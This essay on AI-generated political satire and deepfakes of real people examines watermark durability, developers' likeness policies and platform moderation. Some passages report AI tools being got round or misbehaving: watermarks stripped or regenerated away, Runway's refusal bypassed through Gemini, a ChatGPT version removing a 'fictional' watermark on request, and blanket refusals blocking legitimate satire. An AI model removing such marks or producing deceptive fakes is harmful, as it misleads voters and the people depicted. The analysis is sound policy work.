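Labelling some items can make the others look more trustworthy. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues call this *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020). In one of their experiments, people who saw no warnings considered sharing about 30% of the false headlines. Other participants saw warnings on some of the false headlines, and considered sharing 16% of those but 36% of the false headlines without warnings.

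Those warnings came from fact-checkers, and labels on AI images may have a weaker effect. Still, if a few large companies mark everything their models produce, people may likewise learn to trust unmarked clips, including those from models that add no mark and copies with the mark removed. Pennycook and colleagues found that the effect disappeared when true headlines carried a "verified" stamp. The equivalent for video would be reliable marks on genuine recordings, which cameras and news organisations would have to supply.

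### How well marks survive

The Harris video lost its title on the day it appeared, and the label on the Marcos reel lasted about a week. A mark inside the picture lasts longer than a title, but it can still be removed. When OpenAI released Sora 2 in autumn 2025, it put a visible, moving watermark on the videos. Within about a week, the technology site 404 Media reported on websites that removed it.

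Provenance data records, in a file's metadata or in an invisible watermark, that someone made or altered the file with AI. Metadata is more fragile than a watermark. In October 2025 the *Washington Post* uploaded a Sora video carrying Content Credentials, a widely adopted metadata standard, to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was AI-made, and they had to open the description to see this.

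An invisible watermark changes the pixels slightly, in a pattern that software can detect. Google DeepMind's SynthID works this way and is designed to survive cropping and compression, so ordinary reposting threatens it less than deliberate removal does. In *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI*, Zhao and colleagues added noise to watermarked images and then used a generative model to rebuild them. This removed one of the most resilient watermarks they tested from 93–99% of images, while older attacks removed it from no more than 3%. Newer watermarks may resist this attack better.

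Most people who repost a clip won't try to defeat its invisible marks, so the marks are still worth adding. They let a fact-checker or platform quickly establish that a viral confession is synthetic. But they don't help someone who is watching the clip now, and they can't show whether the maker was joking.

### What developers can learn from the rulings

The American rulings limit what a state may punish, so companies remain free to refuse lawful satire. Hawaii's law expressly exempted developers of the technology used to make a fake. Laws on distribution are more relevant to a company that also runs a public feed, because it distributes the clips.

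Developers can still learn from the judges' complaints about bad drafting. A reviewer who had to decide whether a clip is "likely to harm a candidate's electoral prospects" would have the same problem Mendez had with the open-borders example. It is easier to judge whether viewers would believe that the event happened. That test applies equally to flattering and hostile fakes, such as an invented endorsement and an invented confession. It also works all year, so the developer doesn't have to track election calendars in every country.

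Developers can change a picture instead of banning it, which a legislature mostly can't do. For the confession, a model could suggest the version with the singing and the falling bridge. It could also add a small "parody" mark inside the frame and an invisible watermark. A company that requires such a mark isn't compelling speech in the constitutional sense, since the user can go elsewhere. But the practical lesson from California still applies. If the mark covers the joke, satirists will remove it or use another model.

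The evidence from Clark and Lewandowsky suggests that a model should still refuse to make a believable clip of a real person confessing to a serious crime, even if the clip would carry a label. Labels are more useful on clips that are already recognisable as jokes, where they can help the few viewers who would miss the point.

A refusal by one company also does less damage than a statute. Hawaii's law covered anything made with "digital technology", so it could have reached an edited photograph or a video of an impressionist. If a model refuses a request, the user can still draw the cartoon or hire an actor. That difference would shrink if every major developer adopted the same restriction, especially for satirists who can't afford actors.

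## Choosing who may be depicted without consent

A developer has to decide whose likeness its model may use, as well as which jokes it may make. There are four basic policies, and OpenAI has tried all of them since 2023, sometimes using two at once in different products. The policies differ in how they treat the two versions of the prime minister's confession.

| Policy | Where OpenAI has used it | He sings while the bridge falls | He confesses at his desk |
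|---|---|---|---|
| Block all named people | DALL·E 3, from 2023 | Refused | Refused |
| Allow unless the person opts out | ChatGPT images, from March 2025 | Made, unless he has opted out | Made, unless he has opted out or another rule forbids it |
| Allow only with consent | Sora 2, from September 2025 | Refused, unless he agrees | Refused, unless he agrees |
| Judge each request by its content | Election images in ChatGPT, from October 2026 | Made | Refused, or turned into a cartoon |

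Only a content policy reliably separates the two clips, but it is the hardest policy to apply, and it doesn't protect someone who doesn't want strangers using their face at all.

### Blocking everyone

OpenAI designed its DALL·E models not to generate any image of a public figure, according to its *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025). A block like this takes few resources to run, and it protects famous people who have never heard of the model. It protects private people much less. A model that wasn't trained on photos of a particular schoolteacher can't draw her from her name, so the risk to her comes from users who upload her photo.

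Refusing all images of political candidates prevents almost all visual satire of them. OpenAI estimated that ChatGPT refused more than 250,000 requests for images of the candidates in the month before the 2024 US presidential election. Some of those users presumably wanted to deceive voters, but the refusals also stopped cartoonists.

Blocking depictions of everyone at least avoids favouritism. Midjourney, a San Francisco company with a popular image generator, started in 2022 by blocking only one world leader, China's president Xi Jinping. Stanley-Becker and Harwell reported in *Trump, the Pope and Yoda* that its users could still make pictures of Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin. The founder, David Holz, had told users that "we just want to minimize drama". PetaPixel's *Midjourney Bans AI Images of Chinese President Xi Jinping* (2023) also quotes him as worrying that satire would eventually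 put at risk access for people in China.

Boucher reproduces a fuller version of the quotation, in which Holz said that giving people in China access to the technology mattered more than letting users make satire. That is a serious argument, since many people might lose a useful tool so that a few could make jokes. But according to Fox News, the block applied to users everywhere, including in countries where anyone may mock Xi. Holz thought those users were losing little, because satire of China by "random people" added hardly anything.

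Some users complained that Midjourney still allowed images of Biden and Donald Trump. The company blocked images of both before the 2024 election, making its rule more even-handed by removing more satire. Nover's *Midjourney quiets down politics* quotes Holz as telling users, "I don't really care about political speech."

### OpenAI's opt-out list

OpenAI dropped its block in March 2025, when it built image generation into GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users could get a picture of an adult public figure from a text request alone, unless that person had opted out. OpenAI still tried to block realistic pictures of famous people under 18, and any images that broke its rules on erotic, hateful or violent content. It named satire and political speech among the benefits of the change.

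Joanne Jang gave OpenAI's reasons in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*. She accepted that public figures are a difficult case, because news, satire and the interests of the person depicted overlap. She wanted the policy to apply equally to everyone, and she didn't want the company to judge who was "important enough" to be left exposed or protected. An opt-out list let anyone the model could depict decide whether to allow it.

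Jang also said OpenAI had reconsidered what counts as offensive. Its earlier model refused requests such as making a person in a picture heavier, and those refusals implied that being heavier was shameful. The new approach matters for caricature, which depends on exaggerating bodies and faces.

An opt-out is much better for satirists than a block, because it leaves most targets available by default. In October 2025 the Tow Center for Digital Journalism asked six generators to show fifteen public figures at a protest. ChatGPT drew about half of them, including JD Vance, Kamala Harris and all the candidates for mayor of New York, according to CJR's *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself. You Can Too* (2025). The refusals may have come from opt-outs or some other safeguard, and ordinary users can't easily tell which.

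When the policy came out, Willison wondered in *Introducing 4o Image Generation* whether there would be a "stampede" of public figures opting out. The Tow Center's results suggest that there wasn't one among people running for office, at least in the first six months.

An opt-out only helps people who hear about it and are willing to prove who they are. YouTube asks for a government ID and a short video selfie from people who want to use its tool for finding fakes of themselves, according to Biometric Update. A developer would need some similar check to stop pranksters from opting other people out. It would also need a record of each person's face to recognise them in uploaded photos, so people would have to give the developer their facial data to opt out.

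OpenAI's *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025) had a different rule for existing pictures, which told users not to edit an image of any real person without that person's explicit consent. This is a sensible way to protect the schoolteacher. Applied literally to the prime minister, it would stop a satirist from altering a press photograph of him, even though the satirist could ask for a new picture that looked the same.

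### Consent in Sora 2

OpenAI was stricter about video. It launched the Sora app, which ran on its Sora 2 model, on September 30, 2025, with a consent rule for living people. New users recorded their voice and filmed themselves from several angles, then chose who could put the resulting "cameo" (later renamed a "character") in a video. In *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025), OpenAI promised measures to block depictions of any public figure who hadn't made one. The company told CJR that Sora's rule was stricter than ChatGPT's because "hyperrealistic video and audio" raised concerns about likeness and deception.

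Consent gives people a lot of control over their likeness, and some enjoyed letting others use theirs. *OpenAI pauses AI-generated deepfakes of Martin Luther King Jr. on Sora 2* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that the boxer and influencer Jake Paul let users make clips of him, including one in which police confront him over a fake hit-and-run.

Consent is a poor basis for political satire. Under Sora's rules, people could see and delete any video that used their character, including other users' unpublished drafts. OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) describes an optional setting that also limited embarrassing situations. A satirist working under these rules would have to let the target see drafts and delete them. Jake Paul's clips are closer to a celebrity roast, where the guest of honour has agreed to the jokes.

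The consent rule could also be evaded. Reality Defender, a company that detects deepfakes, made deepfakes on Sora within a day of its release. By March 2026, OpenAI let users animate photos of friends and family if they attested that everyone pictured had agreed. This puts responsibility on the user, but OpenAI still doesn't know whether the people pictured have been told.

### Martin Luther King Jr. and the estates

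Dead people can't record a cameo, but Sora at first let users depict many of them freely. This probably encouraged people who couldn't make videos of living politicians to use dead ones instead. Within three weeks, realistic clips of Martin Luther King Jr. stealing from a grocery store, speeding away from police and acting out racial stereotypes had spread on social media, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI blocks MLK Jr. videos on Sora after 'disrespectful depictions'*. Others showed Princess Diana, John F. Kennedy and Malcolm X. Zelda Williams, daughter of the actor Robin Williams, asked people to stop sending her AI videos of her father, and King's daughter Bernice supported her.

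On October 16, OpenAI and King's estate announced that Sora would block videos of King while OpenAI strengthened its limits on depicting historical figures. OpenAI said there were "strong free speech interests" in depicting such people, but that public figures and their families should ultimately control how others use their likeness. Other estates could ask for the same treatment, though Quiroz-Gutierrez noted that it was unclear whether they would have to apply case by case.

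OpenAI's two principles don't fit together well. If a family can override a free speech interest just by asking, the company isn't treating that interest as strong.

Bernice King answered the free speech argument by writing that many of the videos "never rose to the level of free speech" because they were "foolishness", and by pointing out that her father had never held elected office. Her first reply has the same problem as the "outrageousness" standard in *Falwell*, because nobody can reliably separate worthwhile mockery from foolish mockery. The second is a fair reason to treat her father differently from a serving president, but he was one of the most important political figures of his century, and Americans still argue about what he would have supported.

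Her objection is much stronger when it is about what the clips showed. A video of King shoplifting uses his face to make a racial stereotype funnier and has nothing to do with his ideas or conduct. A developer could refuse such clips because of their content and still allow other videos of King.

Blocking King altogether also protects his estate from criticism. In 2018 the estate licensed one of his sermons for a Ram truck advertisement shown during the Super Bowl. Elsewhere in the sermon, King had criticised how advertisers persuade people to buy cars. A satirist who wanted a synthetic King to interrupt the advertisement and complain about it would have needed the estate's permission.

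### Bryan Cranston and the actors' union

Living performers also appeared in Sora videos, despite the consent rule. *Breaking Bad* star Bryan Cranston complained after users made videos of him without his permission. On October 20, 2025, he issued a joint statement with OpenAI, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, two large talent agencies and the agents' trade association. MacRumors' *OpenAI Strengthens Sora Protections Following Celebrity Deepfake Concerns* reports that OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards against copying a voice or likeness without express consent and promised to respond quickly to complaints. George Carlin's family had also complained about the app.

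OpenAI already required consent from living people, so it mainly changed how well it enforced the rule. The two agencies had been much harsher earlier in the month, when they opted their clients out and one called the app "exploitation, not innovation".

A consent rule suits actors well. A realistic video of Bryan Cranston in a new scene is a substitute for the performances he sells, which is the harm publicity rights are supposed to prevent. A president doesn't sell performances as himself, and the public has a much stronger interest in seeing him mocked, but Sora's rule treated him the same way as Cranston.

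### Judging the content

Under a content policy, the decision depends on what a picture shows and how viewers are likely to take it. OpenAI introduced such a policy for a narrow group of requests in October 2026, shortly before the US midterm elections. If a user asks for a picture of election interference, or one that might discourage people from voting, ChatGPT produces a cartoon so that nobody mistakes the scene for evidence. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) presents this as a way to leave room for social commentary. A satirist can still show a party boss stuffing a ballot box, as long as the picture looks like a drawing.

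This kind of policy benefits satirists and their audiences most. Politicians can't stop people from drawing them but keep some protection against convincing fakes. The developer does the most work, because a person or a system has to judge every request. Those judgements will sometimes be inconsistent.

The Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, found an inconsistency between two versions of ChatGPT in tests earlier in 2026. One version offered to put a "fictional" watermark on a fake government memo and refused to take it off. A faster version removed the watermark when asked. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that OpenAI had fixed this by October.

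### What OpenAI allows now

OpenAI closed the Sora app and website on April 26, 2026. OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gave September 24 as the closing date for the API, through which other companies used the model. Field (2026) reported in *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator, civil society critiques lack of redress* that OpenAI also dropped its plans to put video generation in ChatGPT. The company's likeness rules therefore matter mainly for still images.

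OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), whose current version took effect on November 20, forbid using someone's likeness without their consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". Users therefore need permission for a picture that might pass as real, but not for an obvious caricature. A realistic still of a prime minister taking an envelope of cash would break the rule, while one of him singing in front of a falling bridge probably wouldn't.

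The wording is good for satire, but the policies don't explicitly exempt it. A cautious reviewer could decide that any photorealistic face "could confuse authenticity", whatever the rest of the image shows. The safety document for ChatGPT Images 2.5 makes this more likely, because it lists "fabricated" depictions of real people among the things to guard against. Taken literally, "fabricated" covers every picture the model makes of a real person.

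The policies also prohibit political campaigning. OpenAI explains elsewhere that this includes mass-produced images for or against a candidate. A comedian could therefore make a caricature of a governor that her opponent's campaign couldn't mass-produce. One argument for this is that campaigns have money and a direct interest in the election result, but the rule depends on who is speaking and has little to do with the person depicted.

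In practice, OpenAI's new image generator has been more permissive than the written rules. NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026) reported in October that the generator produced images advancing false claims about midterm candidates in 80% of tests.

### Other developers

The Tow Center's test in October 2025 showed how much companies differ. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, depicted all fifteen public figures at the protest. Meta AI refused only Taylor Swift. Google's Gemini had been among the most restrictive, but that month it began making realistic pictures of Biden, Trump, Musk and Swift. Sora refused everyone whose cameo wasn't tagged.

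Written rules are a poor guide to this behaviour. xAI's acceptable-use policy of January 2025 prohibited users from violating anyone's right of publicity, yet Grok raised no objection to any of the fifteen. When the Brennan Center tested Grok in 2026, it replied that election disinformation wasn't on its list of disallowed activities. A chatbot can be wrong about its own rules, but the reply is consistent with how Grok behaved. xAI's policy also banned pornographic depictions of real people, but there was later a scandal over sexual images made with Grok.

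Google's policy, as revised in December 2024, forbids impersonating a living or dead person without disclosure in order to deceive, and it allows exceptions for artistic work. Its focus on deception makes it close to a content policy, and it fits what Gemini started doing in 2025. Meta went further in July 2026 with the tool that let users put any adult with a public Instagram account in a picture. People open public accounts so that others can see their photos, which is weak evidence that they consent to appear in generated pictures.

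Midjourney's *Community Guidelines* are broad. They prohibit "offensive or inflammatory images of celebrities or public figures", which would cover most good political cartoons. In May 2026, ConductAtlas' *Midjourney Community Guidelines* (2026) recorded a clause that forbids pictures that someone could use to harass, defame or hurt a real person, famous or not. This clause is better because it is about harm instead of offence. But nearly any picture of a politician could be used to harass them, so a lot depends on how Midjourney interprets the clause.

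In China, the state sets much of the policy. Since January 2023, regulations have required services that edit faces or voices to prompt users to inform the person depicted and get their separate consent. They also forbid using these services to harm the national image. A Chinese company that allowed satire of Xi Jinping would be taking a serious legal risk.

Developers can't enforce any of these rules on a model that people have downloaded. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, and anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model without the developer seeing the request. Stability AI did this with its image model Stable Diffusion in 2022, and Alibaba has done it with video models. The developer can put conditions in a licence or filter the training data, but it can't keep an opt-out list up to date on other people's computers. Users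 can also train a downloaded model further on photos of one person. When Holz blocked images of Biden and Trump, he predicted that people determined to make deepfakes would find tools tuned on specific people that worked better than Midjourney's (Value the Markets, *AI image-generator Midjourney blocks images of Biden and Trump as election looms*).

### Does an opt-out give the powerful a veto?

The main objection to an opt-out is that it lets politicians forbid jokes about themselves. OpenAI's 2025 list covered any depiction, so a prime minister who signed up could have blocked a newspaper-style cartoon as well as a fake confession. The politicians who least tolerate ridicule are presumably the most likely to sign up. Techdirt's *Midjourney CEO Says ‘Political Satire In China Is Pretty Not Okay’* similarly complained that Xi, one of the world's most repressive officials and one of the most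 deserving of mockery, had become one of the few people exempt from it. American judges protected the baseball cards in *Cardtoons* partly because celebrities rarely license mockery of themselves.

Jang's answer is to treat everyone equally, since it seems unfair to let an actor or a local shopkeeper opt out but not a senator. But an opt-out for a senator has very different effects from one for a shopkeeper. Hardly anyone needs to satirise the shopkeeper, whereas voters benefit from being able to ridicule a senator, who accepted public criticism by taking the job. Defamation law already requires officials to put up with more than private people do.

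Jang's worry about judging who is important enough is more persuasive. It would be unpleasant for a company to rule that one YouTuber counts as a public figure and another doesn't. But a developer can recognize that a prime minister is important without settling those hard cases. It could deny the opt-out to people who hold or seek national office and leave it open to everyone else. This would wrongly let some local mayors and very rich businesspeople opt out, but far less political satire would be lost.

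Another reply is that satirists can use other tools, which is often true. The Brennan Center's testers asked a tool from the video company Runway for a scene of someone tampering with mail ballots, and it replaced the ballots with ordinary mail. They then gave the picture to Gemini, which put the ballots back. But if a refusal is that easy to get around, it doesn't protect the politician much either. Casual users with a joke are the most likely to give up, since they have less reason to persist than someone running a disinformation campaign. The reply also gets weaker as more companies adopt opt-outs, because a politician's staff could send the same form to all of them in an afternoon.

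Companies in the United States are generally free to choose what their models make. They may also cite this freedom to defend a policy, but it isn't a reason to prefer one policy to another. Holz's critics could accept that he was entitled to block Xi and still think he had made a bad decision.

It isn't clear how often politicians have used this veto. ChatGPT drew Vance and Harris half a year after the list opened, so apparently neither had opted out. The objection is about what a thin-skinned leader could do, and a developer can easily address it before that happens. The simplest fix is to let officials opt out of realistic pictures that might be mistaken for real ones, but not out of caricature and other obvious satire. A good content rule would prohibit those realistic pictures anyway.

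### Private people, the newly famous and the dead

A consent rule is the best default for private people. They have no press office to correct a fake, and mocking them rarely serves any public purpose. A developer can't verify consent, but it can ask for it, and it can refuse when the request suggests the person would object, such as when a user uploads a colleague's photo and wants to make her look stupid in front of the office. Requiring a signed form would be unreasonable for a birthday picture of a friend riding a dinosaur.

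Sometimes a private person does something that deserves satire. Suppose a landlord evicts forty tenants just before Christmas and the local paper reports it. A tenant should probably be able to generate a cartoon of him as Scrooge. A realistic video of him laughing at a crying child would be much harder to justify, because few people know what he is really like and many might believe the video.

People who have just become famous raise a similar problem. American defamation law treats some people as public figures only in connection with a controversy they have joined, and developers could borrow this idea. If a clip of a woman shouting at a flight attendant goes viral, a model following this rule would allow jokes about the shouting but not about her marriage. This permission should also fade, because after a year or two she is a private person again, although the model may by then be able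 to generate her face.

Developers who rely on whether the model recognises someone can misjudge people who have only recently become famous. In the Tow Center's test, a month before Zohran Mamdani won the election for mayor, Grok and Meta AI both tried to draw him and neither produced a recognisable likeness. A satirist would have had to upload a photo of Mamdani, and a strict rule on uploaded photos would have treated a leading candidate as a private citizen. It would be better to treat candidates like office-holders from the day they declare. Teenagers who become famous are an exception, and OpenAI's decision to block realistic pictures of public figures under 18 seems right even for those who campaign on political issues.

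It makes sense to treat recent deaths differently from old ones. A realistic video of someone who died last month can be cruel to their family, so a developer has good reason to honour a family's request not to depict them for some years. That reason weakens with time, while historians and satirists still need to depict the person. Depicting someone like Napoleon should not require permission from his heirs. Faked historical footage can still mislead people, but that depends on what the footage shows, not on consent. A realistic clip of Kennedy saying he rigged the 1960 election would be deceptive whether or not his family approved.

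A limit of ten years after death, the initial term in the NO FAKES bill, would have ended the King estate's control in 1978. The developer could still refuse the shoplifting videos because they used racial stereotypes to degrade King, and it could allow the one in which he complains about the truck advertisement.

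## How social platforms judge satire once it is posted

A platform deciding whether a clip stays up has much more information than the developer did. Its reviewers can read the caption, look at the account's other posts, check the view count and hear from the person depicted. They can also label a clip later if they first left it alone, while a developer can't recall a file after releasing it to the user.

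A caption can change what a clip means. In November 2025 a Hungarian political page posted an eight-second AI video of Péter Magyar, then the main opposition leader, losing his temper about campaign robocalls. On its own the video looks like a comic rant, and a developer reading the prompt would have seen nothing more. But in the caption, the page mentioned a real interview that Magyar had left early and told viewers that the video showed why he had been "raging" there, according to Meta's *AI-Generated Video of Hungarian Politician* (2026).

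Unlike the developer, platforms don't see the prompt, so they can't tell whether the user asked for absurd details or asked the model to leave them out. They also often don't know that a clip is synthetic. Meta adds its standard "AI Info" label to a video only when the user discloses the use of AI or when someone escalates the post to a policy team. The Oversight Board (2026), a body Meta set up to review its moderation, found this inadequate for the volume of AI content. It was also concerned by reports that Meta labels only some of the output of its own AI tools.

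### Four sets of rules

YouTube has the most detailed test for AI likenesses. Someone who finds a realistic synthetic version of their own face or voice can ask for its removal under the site's privacy rules. YouTube lists six things its reviewers consider:

- whether the content is synthetic or altered;
- whether the video discloses this to viewers;
- whether other people could identify the person;
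- whether the content is realistic;
- whether it contains parody, satire or other public interest value; and
- whether it shows a well-known person in sensitive behaviour, such as committing a crime or endorsing a product or candidate.

YouTube doesn't give the factors weights. In the prime minister's confession, the parody counts in the user's favour, while the realism and the crime presumably count against the user. The prime minister or his legal representative has to file the complaint, so his party's supporters can't do it for him.

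Meta leaves most fakes of public figures up. It removes "unwanted manipulated imagery" of private adults, but confirmed in its notice on the Oversight Board case about a British councillor that this protection doesn't cover adult public figures. It removes misinformation only if it is likely to contribute to imminent physical harm or to interfere with political processes. It has labels for other fakes, including a "High Risk" label for content that could seriously mislead the public about something important.

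TikTok is stricter. Its guidelines require a clear label on realistic AI content and forbid AI content that "misleads about matters of public importance or that harms individuals", as quoted in ConductAtlas' *AI-Generated Content Labeling Requirement*. That clause has no exception for satire, and a labeled clip can still be removed. The TikTok (2024) rules were more specific, barring fakes that showed public figures being bullied, making an endorsement or receiving one. According to MediaPost's *TikTok Takes Clearer Stance Against AI Misinformation*, the company then moved to the broader wording. The older list was easier to apply, though it would have caught a lot of harmless mock endorsements.

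Advertisers face a tighter rule. TikTok's *Misleading and false content* bars advertisements that misuse a public figure's likeness without permission, particularly in misleading contexts.

X regulates parody mainly through rules for accounts. Under X's *Authenticity* (2025), a parody account must carry a parody label, avoid its target's profile picture, and put a word such as "parody" or "fake" at the start of its name and in its bio. These rules are easy to check but easy to evade. Gizmodo describes accounts with names so long that readers see the word "parody" only if they open the profile.

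For individual posts, X bars sharing fabricated media "as authentic" if it could cause widespread confusion or serious harm, but allows sharing it in "non-deceptive ways". Under this rule, Christopher Kohls's Harris video would probably be allowed as he posted it, but a repost presenting it as a real advertisement might not be. X also warns that it may not act when it can't reliably tell whether media is misleading, which protects some deception as well as some satire.

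In January 2026, X's owner, Elon Musk, promoted a new warning on edited visuals. The account that announced the feature said it covered fakes used "to trick people", according to PetaPixel's *Elon Musk Announces ‘Manipulated Media’ Label on X Images* (2026), but there were few details about how X would decide which visuals to label.

| Platform | Allows | Labels or restricts | Removes |
|---|---|---|---|
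| YouTube | Likenesses that survive the six-factor review | May give the uploader time to trim or blur | Realistic likenesses, after a complaint from the person |
| Meta | Most fakes of public figures | "AI Info" and "High Risk" labels | Posts that break another rule, such as hate speech |
| TikTok | Labelled AI content that neither misleads nor harms | Can keep misinformation out of the main feed | AI content that misleads on public matters or harms individuals |
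| X | Labelled parody accounts; non-deceptive sharing | Can limit a post's reach | Deceptive fakes likely to cause serious harm or confusion |

The confession video could therefore stay up on Meta with a label but come down on TikTok. The outcome could depend on whether someone complains on YouTube, and on how the post is worded on X. A developer can't defer to "platform rules" as a single standard.

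### An obvious edit with an ugly caption

In October 2022 Joe Biden put an "I Voted" sticker on his adult granddaughter's chest and kissed her cheek. Someone later edited the footage into a loop so that he appeared to touch her inappropriately. A Facebook user posted the loop with a caption calling him "a sick pedophile", and Meta left the post up.

In *Altered Video of President Biden* (2024), the Oversight Board upheld Meta's decision to leave the video up because Meta's policy on manipulated media covered only AI-made video of people saying things they hadn't said. The Biden clip used ordinary editing and showed him doing something he hadn't done. The Board also thought the edit was obvious enough that it probably wouldn't mislead an average user.

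The Board upheld Meta's decision but called the policy incoherent, and it was right. A false video of someone taking a bribe can do as much damage as one of him admitting it, whatever software made it. Meta agreed to change the policy. According to Oversight Board's *Meta Makes Significant Changes to Manipulated Media Policy*, the company accepted three recommendations:

- it would label manipulated media instead of removing it, unless the post broke another rule;
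- it would cover audio, and actions as well as speech; and
- it would cover fakes regardless of how someone made them.

This is good for satirists, since a label does less damage than a removal. But the Board's point about obviousness has become weaker as models improve. According to CyberScoop, Meta's officials told the Board that they judge whether a video would fool an average user partly by looking for unnatural faces, odd pixels and lips out of sync with the sound, and those flaws are disappearing.

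The worst accusation in the post was also in the caption, which nobody would have asked a video model to write, so no model could have refused it.

### Ugly words attributed to someone else

On December 24, 2020, a Facebook user in the United States adapted a popular cartoon in which a sweating man can't decide which of two buttons to press. The user replaced the man's face with a Turkish flag. One button read "The Armenian Genocide is a lie" and the other "The Armenians were terrorists that deserved it". Moderators disagreed about which rule the post broke, and Facebook finally said it had removed the post for hate speech. Meta (2021) explained that it did not allow hate speech "even in the context of satire".

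The Oversight Board overturned the removal. Most members thought the meme fell under an exception for posts that condemn hatred, because the cartoon format shows two choices to expose a contradiction, in this case that Turkey's government both denied the genocide and justified it. The majority added that Facebook's satire exception, which the company had never published, could also cover the meme. A minority found the user's purpose too unclear and objected to the generalisation about Armenians.

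Facebook promised to add the satire exception to its public rules, according to Gizmodo's *Facebook Will Clarify Its ‘Satire Exception’ for Moderating Content*. The published version is narrow, permitting otherwise forbidden material only if the satirist is mocking it, or attributing it to someone else to mock or criticise it. This wording is useful because it doesn't require anyone to decide whether the joke is funny, and it doesn't excuse a slur just because it was meant as a joke.

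The Oversight Board also wanted moderators to investigate further, or escalate, when they weren't sure whether a meme was satirical. In a later case about Meta's removal of a satirical Instagram post featuring Elon Musk, the Board complained that Meta had reported doing this but had published nothing to prove it.

### "Intended for comedic effect"

In the councillor's case, decided on September 17, 2026, the Board considered how much weight to give a claim that a post is comedy. In November 2025 a Facebook user posted a realistic video of a Labour councillor in Scotland welcoming refugees "even if they rape our women, because white people do that too". She had never said this. The album also contained what seems to be a real photograph that named her and other women at a protest against the far right, and its caption accused her of tax evasion without evidence.

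The councillor and another person reported the video, but no human at Meta reviewed it, even after both appealed. When the Board took up the case, Meta decided that the video needed no label because it "seems intended for comedic effect" and so was unlikely to deceive the public. Meta had used the same words to explain why it did not label the Magyar video.

According to EFCSN's *Public comment by the European Fact-Checking Standards Network on an AI-Generated Video*, Magyar's gestures were exaggerated and the voice didn't resemble his, so viewers had some clues that the video was fake. The other video showed the councillor calmly saying something that people hostile to her already believed she thought. Meta inferred what viewers would believe from what the maker seemed to want. The fact-checkers argued that satirical intent should never exempt AI content from labels. That goes a little far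 for a clip nobody could believe, but it's a safer rule than Meta's.

The Oversight Board has not ruled on the Magyar case. The user deleted the post after the Board had accepted the case (Oversight Board, *Board to Address AI-Generated Video of Politician Posted Before Hungarian Election*, 2026), and by then Magyar was prime minister.

In the councillor's case, the Oversight Board ordered Meta to remove the video. A majority held that it was hate speech because it accused refugees as a group of serious sexual crimes. Without the hate speech, the majority would have left the video up with a "High Risk" label. One minority thought the video attacked the councillor's supposed views, not refugees, and deserved more protection as political speech. If misinformation had been the only issue, some members would have preferred the milder "AI Info" label, while others would have removed the video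 because Meta applies so few labels in practice.

The video and the Turkish meme both attribute offensive words to their targets, but the meme exaggerated positions its target had taken, while the video invented one. The minority has a point that the video was aimed at the councillor. Still, satire that depends on a belief its target doesn't hold works mostly as a false report of what the target believes.

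The Board decided a second case that day. Someone had altered a news interview with a young Muslim woman who volunteered for a women's health campaign. In the altered version, she announced she had an official health role, then gave advice on staying in shape while eating junk food. Meta left the video up because its protection against manipulated imagery didn't cover fabricated conduct, according to Meta's *AI-Generated Video of Female Campaigner* (2026). That gap is strange, since most deepfakes show fabricated conduct. The Board overturned this decision too.

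Meta has to follow the Board's decisions on individual posts but can reject its general recommendations. The two rulings contained nine recommendations, which Meta had 60 days to answer (Constantin, 2026, *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate*). One was to give AI content priority when users report it (Bell, 2026, *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes are 'consistently and fundamentally inadequate'*). That might have helped the councillor more than any change to the definition of satire, since nobody had looked at her complaint.

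### How often platforms get satire wrong

There is good evidence that platforms make mistakes about satire in both directions, but no good evidence of how often. Transparency reports generally count removals by the rule that a post broke, and satire isn't a rule, so a wrongly removed joke is counted as hate speech or harassment.

After the Turkish meme case, Meta began letting people who appeal explain why they posted something, a change described in Meta's *Adding Context to User Appeals* (2025). The Oversight Board later reported that Meta had received more than seven million appeals over hate speech removals in February 2024 alone. About eight in ten of those users gave a reason, and about a third of them chose "it was a joke", which is almost two million claims of joking in a month. Many were surely excuses, since anyone can select that option. But if only one in a hundred was real satire,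 Meta had removed nearly 19,000 satirical posts.

In August 2024 Facebook took down an image that put Kamala Harris and her running mate Tim Walz into the poster for the film *Dumb and Dumber*, in which the two men grab each other's nipples through their clothes. Meta had applied its ban on derogatory sexualised photo edits. A reviewer who didn't recognise the poster would have seen two politicians groping each other. The Oversight Board called the meme a "commonplace satirical image", as quoted in TheWrap's *Facebook Oversight Board Unblocks Harris-Walz ‘Dumb and Dumber’ Meme as Political Satire*. The Board (2024) contrasted it with AI nudes of public figures, which the same ban properly covers, and warned Meta about over-enforcing the ban against political speech.

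TikTok checks uploads with automated systems before they appear. It reports in its *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026) that over 96% of the content these systems removed in 2024 came down before anyone had viewed it. That is a good result for nudity, but a joke removed at that stage has no viewers who could object. TikTok limits automatic removal to clear-cut violations and sends doubtful cases to human moderators, who can also review videos that become popular.

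Human review doesn't always correct wrongful removals. Full Fact's *Why is TikTok penalising content designed to highlight misinformation?* (2026) reports that TikTok removed the fact-checking charity's own video about false claims, rejected its appeal, and admitted a moderation error only after the charity published a complaint. Satirists are vulnerable to the same mistake because they, like fact-checkers, repeat falsehoods to expose them.

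Platforms also miss deceptive material because there is too much of it. Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board is fine with leaving manipulated content on Facebook* describes a manipulated protest video from the Philippines that about 100,000 people viewed. Meta's systems flagged it and put it in a queue for fact-checkers, who never reached it. A developer who allows a risky clip and hopes the platform will deal with it is relying on a review that may never happen.

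### Tools that search for a face

YouTube's likeness detection tool compares uploads with the faces of enrolled people and shows them any matches, so the subject of a parody can find it and ask YouTube to remove it. SentiSense's *Meta's Oversight Board Demands Better AI-Content Moderation Policy* reports that YouTube has extended its deepfake reporting tool to journalists and government officials. This is valuable for a councillor with no staff, but a president's office can also use the tool to find clips that mock him.

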